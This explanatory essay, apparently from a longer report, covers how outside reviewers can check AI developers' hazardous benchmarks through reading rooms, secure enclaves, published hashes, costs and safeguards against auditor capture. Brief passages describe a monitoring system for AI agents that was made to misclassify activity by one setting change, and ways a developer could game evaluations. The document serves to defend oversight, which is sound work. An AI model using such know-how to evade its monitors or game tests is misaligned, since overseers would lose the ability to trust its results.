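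Lawyers and regulators have long used reading rooms. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe how experts in American patent cases inspect a rival company's source code. The experts use secured computers at a lawyer's office, which logs every inspection, and they take no copies away. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems.

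A reviewer in a reading room often needs to look things up. If she types a restricted question into a search engine or chatbot, she discloses it to the company that runs the service. To avoid this, the holder can provide a second computer with textbooks and papers already on it, or the reviewer can note general search terms and look them up afterwards.

Secure computing environments are common in research on health records, where staff screen results before releasing them. If the developer does the screening, it could hold back an embarrassing result as well as a hazardous one, so the contract's limits on redaction should cover the screened results too.

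When the holder runs the reviewer's code, little hazardous material can leak, but the output is weak evidence. A developer could run the code on a cleaned-up version of the benchmark or invent the output, and the reviewer would have no way to tell. The arrangement works better if an intermediary with no stake in the result holds the files.

### Ordinary controls and the failures they address

Charnock and colleagues note that stolen login details are one of the most common ways attackers get into an organisation's systems, and that leaked keys can keep working for months. Most of the usual precautions are cheap and apply to any arrangement where the reviewer logs in.

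| Control | Failure it addresses | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (access only to the files the check requires) | One stolen account exposes the whole collection | Misuse of the files she does need |
| Expiring accounts | A forgotten account still works a year later | Anything that happens before the account expires |
| Logs of who opened what | Nobody can tell who saw a leaked file | Leaks outside the system; suspicious activity that nobody looks for |
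| Two-factor login | A thief with only a password gets in | Misuse by the reviewer herself |
| Managed devices (computers the holder controls) | Malware or automatic backup copies files from a personal laptop | Photographs of the screen |
| Marked copies | Nobody can trace a leaked copy to its source | Text that someone has retyped or paraphrased |

Logs can also put the reviewer at a disadvantage. A developer that runs the online viewer can see that she spent two hours on question 41 and can prepare a reply before she has written anything. An intermediary could keep the logs instead and open them only if it suspects a leak.

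Monitoring systems need testing. When METR examined how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, it found that changing one setting made the system misclassify some of the agents' activity, which then became much less likely to be checked. The holder of biological files could run a simple test by having a colleague download something unusual and seeing whether anyone notices.

None of these controls can make a reviewer forget what she has read. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar cooling-off period before assessors join a developer's competitors. A wait helps protect trade secrets, which lose value with time, but a dangerous protocol may be just as dangerous a year later. The only reliable protection is to decide beforehand what the reviewer needs to read. She is unlikely to remember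 300 questions in detail, but she could easily remember one important sentence, so the holder should black out that sentence if the check doesn't depend on it.

### When both sides have something to hide

A reviewer may want to run her own private questions on the developer's model, in which case both she and the developer have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this the mutual privacy problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*.

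They define it with sets. Let P<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator needs from the owner. If the two overlap, there is a privacy problem. Let P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>M</sub> be the same things with the roles reversed. The problem is mutual if

P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

that is, if each side needs something the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need details of how the developer built the model, which could help competitors. The developer rarely needs to see the test questions for their own sake, but it may want proof that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the obvious way to get that is to watch what she types.

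Evaluators hide their questions mainly to keep them out of training data, and sometimes because the questions are hazardous. A developer that knows the scoring method could also tune its model to it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position.

Outside evaluators usually reach a model through the developer's servers, where the developer could record every question. Some developers promise certain customers to keep no data, but an evaluator can't easily verify this. For this reason, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" portion of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, and not on the fully private portion.

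There is a reasonable case for letting developers see more. After one early outside evaluation, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the evaluators find more problems if they had known the evaluators' approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can provide much of this help by telling evaluators more about the model. Evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they would keep their independence.

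One solution is a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. Developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. With a secure enclave, they can rely partly on hardware instead.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer that the computer's operator can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a developer and an evaluator can share one:

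1. **Isolated hardware.** The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
2. **Proof of which code is running.** As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, and the chip signs the list of hashes. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. It also sends a fresh random number for the signed list to include, so that nobody can reuse an old list.
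3. **Loading.** If everything matches, the developer sends its model and the evaluator sends her questions, both encrypted, directly into the enclave.
4. **Approval.** Each side reviews the code that will run. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved it.
5. **Agreed outputs.** Only the agreed results leave, and they go only to the agreed recipients. The enclave then shuts down.

Engineers call the second step remote attestation, which is a machine's signature on a list of software. It is different from an institute's public statement about what its staff have read.

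A hash is useful in this step only if people know what software it stands for. Ideally, the source code is public, and anyone who builds the software from it gets the same hash. If some of the code is secret, its owner can black out those parts, and a checking tool confirms that they use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

The agreed output caps how much information a malicious program could leak. A score between 0 and 300 carries about 8 bits, roughly one letter of text. A list of 300 right-or-wrong marks could carry about 37 letters. A thousand runs that each return a score could carry about 1,000 letters, enough for a paragraph of instructions, so both sides should also agree on the number of runs.

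### The 2024 pilot

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tried this arrangement with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial as the first practical two-organisation test of an enclave on NVIDIA's H100, a chip widely used for AI.

Both sides used public substitutes for their secret material. GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Each side also supplied a fake version of its material in the same format, so that a researcher could write the evaluation code without seeing the original.

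After both organisations had reviewed and approved the code, the enclave ran it on Microsoft's cloud. The setup hid the biology questions from Anthropic and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from the institute. Anthropic did see the code that fed the questions to the model, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). Only the researcher who had started the evaluation received the results.

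The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Loading the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest working out what they were approving. Participants found the technical detail excessive and asked for something as simple as the padlock that web browsers show for a secure site. In their paper on access levels, Charnock and colleagues list the need for all parties to be online at once as a further burden.

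The main technical gap was that the researcher could see the model's full architecture, which companies often keep secret. This didn't matter for GPT-2, but it would for a commercial model. The pilot also used a single enclave, while the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those chips could reveal proprietary details.

### From stand-ins to a commercial model

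*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that publishes signed results in a public log. Each entry links a score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A small open model running in an enclave on ordinary processors produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. If each answer to a 300-question benchmark took 500 tokens, the test would last almost 23 hours instead of about 12 minutes. Most of the delay came from using ordinary processors. NVIDIA's newer chips can run enclaves themselves, with a reported slowdown of less than 5%.

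The first test with real secrets on both sides followed in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, in an enclave. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered chemical and biological weapons, among other hazards, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

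The technical report describes the method but gives no scores, and most of its authors work for Google or OpenMined. It openly acknowledges the gaps. AVERI could not inspect everything that ran, because the model depended on some of Google's private code, but it accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also can't rebuild one layer of the software to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the proof.

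The last gap seems the most serious. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud company unless that company colludes with the chip's manufacturer. In this test, Google was both the cloud company and the developer of the model AVERI was testing, so AVERI was relying partly on Google to show that Google could not see AVERI's prompts. Using another company's cloud and an independent verification service would give better protection.

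### What an enclave can't guarantee

Enclaves can have ordinary software flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits audited one that WhatsApp uses to run AI features on private messages and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. According to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the system loaded some settings after computing the hashes. An insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those settings to run malicious code while the signed proof still looked correct. Anyone who plans to rely on an enclave for hazardous material should first have a specialist check it for this kind of flaw.

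Experts also disagree about how well enclaves resist someone with physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to keep such a person out. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that designers have tended to trade resistance to physical attacks for speed, so users need to judge the machine's location separately. An evaluator who wants to hide questions from a developer should therefore be wary of an enclave in the developer's own building.

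Even a flawless enclave shows only which code ran on which files. The signed proof will still be valid if the developer loads a weaker model than the one it sells or removes unfavorable questions from its benchmark. The reviewer can send the same harmless prompts to the enclave and the public model and compare the answers, which should expose a crude substitution. Schnabl and colleagues propose a stronger check, which is to run the public model in an enclave too, so that users could confirm that its hash matches the tested version.

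An auditor still has to read the answer key. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes running an openly available language model inside an enclave as that auditor. This is attractive for hazardous biology because the operators can erase everything the model has seen. The model might do well at finding duplicate questions or miscounted refusals, but it would judge a disputed virology answer poorly because it may share the mistakes of the models the benchmark is meant to test.

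### Publishing a hash with the paper

A hash lets a later reviewer confirm that nobody has changed a file since the study came out. SHA-256, a standard method, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. Changing even one letter gives a completely different code. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The code doesn't reveal the file's contents, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

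The developer freezes the benchmark file before testing, computes its hash code, and prints the code in the paper or system card along with the method used to compute it. Three years later, a reviewer who gets the file from an intermediary can recompute the code in seconds. If the codes match, she has the same file. If they don't, someone may have altered the file, or may only have opened it in a spreadsheet program and saved it in a slightly different format. The holder should therefore keep an untouched original. Hidden marks that identify each reviewer's copy also change the code, so the reviewer should check the original before the holder adds them.

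A reviewer who sees only 60 of the 300 questions can't check a code for the whole file, because she would need the other 240 to compute it. The developer can solve this by publishing a separate code for each question and its answer. Before computing each code, it adds a long random string to the text, and it later gives the reviewer the strings for her 60 questions. If the strings weren't added, someone who knew the wording of a question with five possible answers could compute the code for each answer and see which one matched.

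The developer should publish the codes somewhere it can't quietly edit, such as a journal or a public log. It should also publish only one set for each benchmark, because otherwise it could prepare several versions and later produce the most flattering one.

A matching hash does not show that the questions were good or that the developer used that file to get its score. An enclave can include the file's hash in the signed result, so the developer could prove that its 62% score came from the same questions the virologist later reads.

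## Counting the costs and guarding against capture

Publishing a hash costs a developer almost nothing, but most other safeguards require people's working time. Whoever pays for that time, or chooses who does the work, may gain influence over the result.

### What one review costs

Suppose two virologists check the same 60 random items from the invented 300-item benchmark. At 20 minutes an item, the reading takes each of them 20 hours, or 40 hours in total. The table adds the write-up and the rest of the work. Its hours and rates are also invented, because real prices are hard to find. *Data sharing policy design for consortia*, which discusses access to genetic data, describes the costs of managing access as largely hidden.

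| Item | Hours | Rate per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 60 items, two virologists | 40 | $150 | $6,000 |
| Settling disagreements and writing up | 20 | $150 | $3,000 |
| Vetting both reviewers | 6 | $60 | $360 |
| Drafting and negotiating the agreement | 25 | $300 | $7,500 |
| Preparing the files and checking the draft for hazards | 10 | $150 | $1,500 |
| Supervising the reading room | 20 | $60 | $1,200 |
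| Two managed laptops | – | – | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **121** | | **$21,560** |

The legal work costs more than the virologists' reading time. The total falls to $13,560 for a second review that reuses the laptops and needs only five hours of legal work because both sides start from the first contract. A standard agreement that several developers accept would therefore save more than any cut in reviewers' fees.

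Reading takes longer when the score is closer to the threshold, because more items are needed. In the earlier sampling example, 21 items were enough at a score of 62%, and two reviewers would need 14 hours to read them. At 74%, they would need 126 hours to read the 189 items required.

A scheme may run out of qualified people before it runs out of money. Ten 60-item reviews a month would require 400 hours of reading, roughly the working time of two and a half full-time virologists. Request schemes avoid most of this expense because applicants do the reading in their own time, but that favours applicants whose employers will pay for those hours.

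Secure systems also take up reviewers' time. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project handles requests for companies' clinical trial data. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of providing the data. Sending password-protected files was cheap and let researchers use their own software, but it made leaks easier. A secure online platform was expensive and hard to learn, and it sometimes closed without warning and lost people's work. Researchers abandoned 19 of the 82 projects that got access to Johnson & Johnson's data, in some cases because they lacked the statistical skill to work on the platform.

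### How long approval takes

Data access committees, which decide who may use restricted genetic and health data, are the closest well-studied equivalent to these schemes. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 35 committee members around the world. About 36% said their committee decided within a week, while 58% said it took at least two weeks, including 27% who said it took at least a month.

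Most respondents (57%) said their committee received fewer than ten new requests a month, but 71% said the work was not part of their job description. Six said their committee received more than 100 requests a month, and only two said it reviewed that many, so some committees may have been falling behind.

Applicants report much longer waits. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* describes a survey in which 80 researchers had used dbGaP, a US government archive. On their first application, 30 got the data in under three months and another 30 in three to four months. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* puts the wait at two to three months for a simple application and up to six for a complicated one. One request to a Canadian partner took more than six months and needed approval from Canada's finance ministry.

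The two sets of figures are compatible because a committee counts the days it spends on a request, while an applicant also counts the weeks that university lawyers spend on the contract. Filling in the form is quicker, and took 30 to 60 minutes on one clinical trial platform, according to *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis*.

A three-month wait is too long for checking a new AI model. Kalkar and colleagues cite a timeline in which leading developers release models about two months apart, so the reviewer might get the files after the next model is out. A scheme can save much of this time by vetting a pool of reviewers and signing agreements with their employers in advance. It can also publish a sample completed application, since 71% of the committee members named incomplete forms as a common cause of delay.

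### Four routes to capture

A reviewer or gatekeeper is captured when they come to serve their own circle or the people they are supposed to check. This can happen without bribery or even a conscious decision.

The most familiar route to capture is for the developer to pick or pay the reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. AI developers also mostly choose their own evaluators. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic formed a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consultancy Accenture. Readers have to judge Accenture's work knowing that Anthropic chose it, though that isn't evidence that Accenture will be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues have a stake too, since they work for organisations that evaluate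 AI and could gain from compulsory evaluations.

Removing the fee doesn't fully prevent capture, because reviewers also need access to the next model. A reviewer whose research depends on that access has a reason to describe a serious flaw as a minor one. Reviewers don't always give in to this pressure. METR depends on developers for access, yet it publicly called some of Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A small university team with a single project that depends on access might find such criticism harder.

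The third route to capture is the small pool of qualified people, who often share funders, employers and opinions. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, funded the Active Site laboratory trial together with Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, and the Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with the trial's design and operations. They declare no competing interests.

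That declaration does not contradict the acknowledgements. Such statements usually cover the authors' own interests, and the paper discloses the funding and the help on the same page. But someone who read only the declaration would miss both, so it would be clearer to put all of this in one place.

Several people connected with the trial have also contributed elsewhere to the debate about withheld evidence. Luca Righetti, one of its two senior authors, co-wrote the comparison of model reports with Reed and McCaslin. Hong and colleagues thank Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* and the proposal for embedded assessments; Jassi Pannu, who helped define the Biosecurity Data Levels; and Bruce Wittmann of the Paraphrase Project. None of this suggests bad faith, and people who know the field give better comments than people who don't. But if they share a mistaken assumption, such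 as one about how much a written protocol helps a novice, adding another reviewer from the same circle is unlikely to expose it.

The fourth route is the gatekeeper's own interest in how large the risk appears. An organisation that guards hazardous information matters more, and may raise money more easily, if people think the hazard is large. A firm that sells audits to developers may win more customers if it tends to find little risk. Developers can gain from both a low risk rating for the model and a high hazard rating for the test material.

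A suspicious reader could apply either story to the Active Site trial. Its finding of no significant benefit from AI is convenient for the companies behind one funder and inconvenient for anyone who raises money by warning about AI and biology. The trial's registered analysis plan is better evidence than either story. Motives are hard to prove, so a scheme should look for errors that mostly go in one direction. The gatekeepers have probably been too cautious if the independent re-ratings suggested earlier usually lower the hazard rating, and too lax if they usually raise it.

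### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their auditors, under rules that were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than the cost of taking and analysing the required samples.

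Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly put about half of the plants under new rules:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
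3. **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The colleges also made unannounced visits to some of the plants audited under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new rules, the share of false readings was 23 percentage points (80%) lower.

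Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules. This suggests that the incentives changed the firms' behaviour, and that the result did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest audit. The share of readings that met the legal standard rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

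Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. That evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomise the timing.

Several differences limit what an AI scheme can learn from the trial:

- **Measurement.** A college can measure the same chimney again, but two honest virologists may disagree about the same answer.
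- **Supply.** Forty-two audit firms worked in the sample in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. Few people can audit a virology benchmark.
- **Enforcement.** Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off. Even so, about 30% of the plants under each set of rules filed no audit, and a developer under a voluntary scheme can refuse more easily.
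- **Money.** The pool came from research funds, so the trial did not test whether an industry would pay into one.
- **Direction.** The old system rewarded auditors for finding too little pollution. The trial is poor evidence about reviewers who gain from finding too much risk.

Still, Gujarat's old system had both accreditation and rotation, and more than a quarter of its readings were false, which should worry anyone who plans to rely on those safeguards.

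### Which remedies block which route

| Remedy | Route it mainly blocks | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The developer picks the reviewer | Everyone in the pool may think alike |
| Pooled funding | The developer pays the reviewer | Somebody still has to fill and run the pool |
| Back-checks | Reviewers go easy to keep their fees or access | The second reviewer may have the same blind spot |
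| A place for a declared sceptic | Reviewers share opinions; gatekeepers gain from one answer | One person is easy to outvote |
| Reasons for refusals | Gatekeepers protect their own position | Reasons can be vague |
| Public log of requests | The same | It misses people who never applied |
| Appeals | The same | The appeal panel may come from the same circle |
| Fixed terms | Gatekeepers try to please whoever reappoints them | A small field soon runs out of people |

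Random assignment helps less in a small field. Suppose a pool has 12 qualified virologists, eight of whom have received grants from the same funder. If the scheme draws two at random, there is a 42% chance that both come from those eight. Drawing one reviewer from the eight and one from the other four removes that risk, but those four then do half of the reviewing.

Pooled funding needs a source of money that no developer can cut off. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes developers pay into a fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. To guard against bias in either direction, evaluators would not be paid more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating evaluations,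 and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

Without such a law, a trust is the nearest substitute. Meta put $130 million into one for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about Meta's content decisions. The trust holds the board members' contracts, but the board still depends on Meta for further money. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to payment by the audited company, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

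Back-checks take little enough time for almost any scheme to run them. Rechecking 12 of the 60 items takes another virologist four hours. If the first reviewers missed ten flawed answers, a random recheck has a 91% chance of including at least one of them. If they missed only three, the chance is about half. The scheme should choose the 12 items after the reviewers finish, so that nobody knows in advance which ones need extra care.

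A declared sceptic is someone who has publicly argued against the conclusion that most of the panel expects. On a panel of biosecurity specialists, that might be a virologist who thinks written instructions matter little without hands-on skill. When the panel is reviewing a developer's claim that its model is safe, the sceptic might be someone who has argued that such claims are too optimistic. Kalkar and colleagues say that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones, and leave them to further research. Reserving a place for a sceptic avoids having to measure anyone's neutrality. The scheme can give the sceptic real influence by letting them choose some of the checks and publish a short dissent, but it should not let them release hazardous text alone.

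A public log should record withdrawals and requests that applicants had to narrow, as well as refusals. By August 2018, the YODA Project had received 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's clinical trial data. It had approved 90 and rejected none, which was probably generous, but reviewers had also sent back 36 for revision, and eight had been withdrawn by applicants or closed by the project. A log that counted only refusals would have omitted the revisions, withdrawals and closures.

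Ross and colleagues include staff from two of the companies whose data the project shared, so outsiders' accounts are a useful supplement. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* describes an independent team's attempt to obtain trial data. The team asked YODA for three studies in May 2020 but did not receive them until October 2021, largely because the data were not available at first. Pfizer refused the team's request for one study through another platform, citing insufficient scientific merit. A company that can use this reason can reject almost any critic. Refusals should therefore cite a specific published rule, so that an appeal panel can test the company's reasons against it.

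Another YODA practice worth copying is that reviewers judge each proposal without knowing who wrote or funded it, so they can't favour friends or punish critics. An access scheme for hazardous material has to verify who applicants are, but one person can check identity and background, and another can judge the request with the names removed.

### Whether gatekeeping is worth it

Supporters of open publication can argue that controlling access takes a great deal of money and time and keeps out useful criticism. An open benchmark needs no contracts, vetting or waiting, and the person who finds an error in it may be someone no committee would have thought to invite. According to *Genomics and Privacy*, open genetic databases put almost no burden on large centres or small laboratories, while controlled ones often require an ethics board's permission. Controlled access may also get little use.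 Of the 82 YODA projects with access to Johnson & Johnson's data, 11 had led to a publication by August 2018, although most of the others were still in progress.

The benefit of secrecy may also be small, given the Active Site trial's result and the ease of removing safeguards from open-weight models.

This argument is convincing for most evaluation material. Spending $21,560 to let two people inspect a harmless rubric is worse than publishing it. The argument is weaker for an expert-checked answer key on hazardous techniques. The trial tested novices using mid-2025 models, and a skilled attacker with a newer model might benefit more from the key. Publication also can't be undone, and it could ruin the test.

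The opposite view is that nobody outside the developer should see the hazardous files. Every extra reader could leak them, vetting will sometimes fail, and an intermediary that holds many such files could attract thieves. If outside checks seldom change a decision, even a small risk may not be worth taking.

The developer's own staff already have the files, so letting two reviewers read 60 items in a supervised room adds little to the risk of a leak. Without any outside check, a faulty answer key could lead a company to release a dangerous model or restrict a useful one, and nobody outside would know why. The risk of a leak is a much stronger objection to depositing complete protocols with an intermediary. If reviewers can check the claim without seeing a protocol, the developer should keep it.

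Capture is the hardest problem for defenders of gatekeeping. Readers know they are taking a company's word when it publishes nothing, but they may think someone has checked a result that a captured reviewer approved. Under Gujarat's old rules, plants paid for audits, auditors filed them, and officials reviewed them mostly as a formality because they thought the readings were useless. Industry went to court to have the requirement abolished, and lost. The trial of new audit rules suggests that such a system can be fixed, but those rules included regular checks on the auditors' own work. In the invented review, that means finding $600 for the four-hour recheck before spending $3,000 on a third reader.
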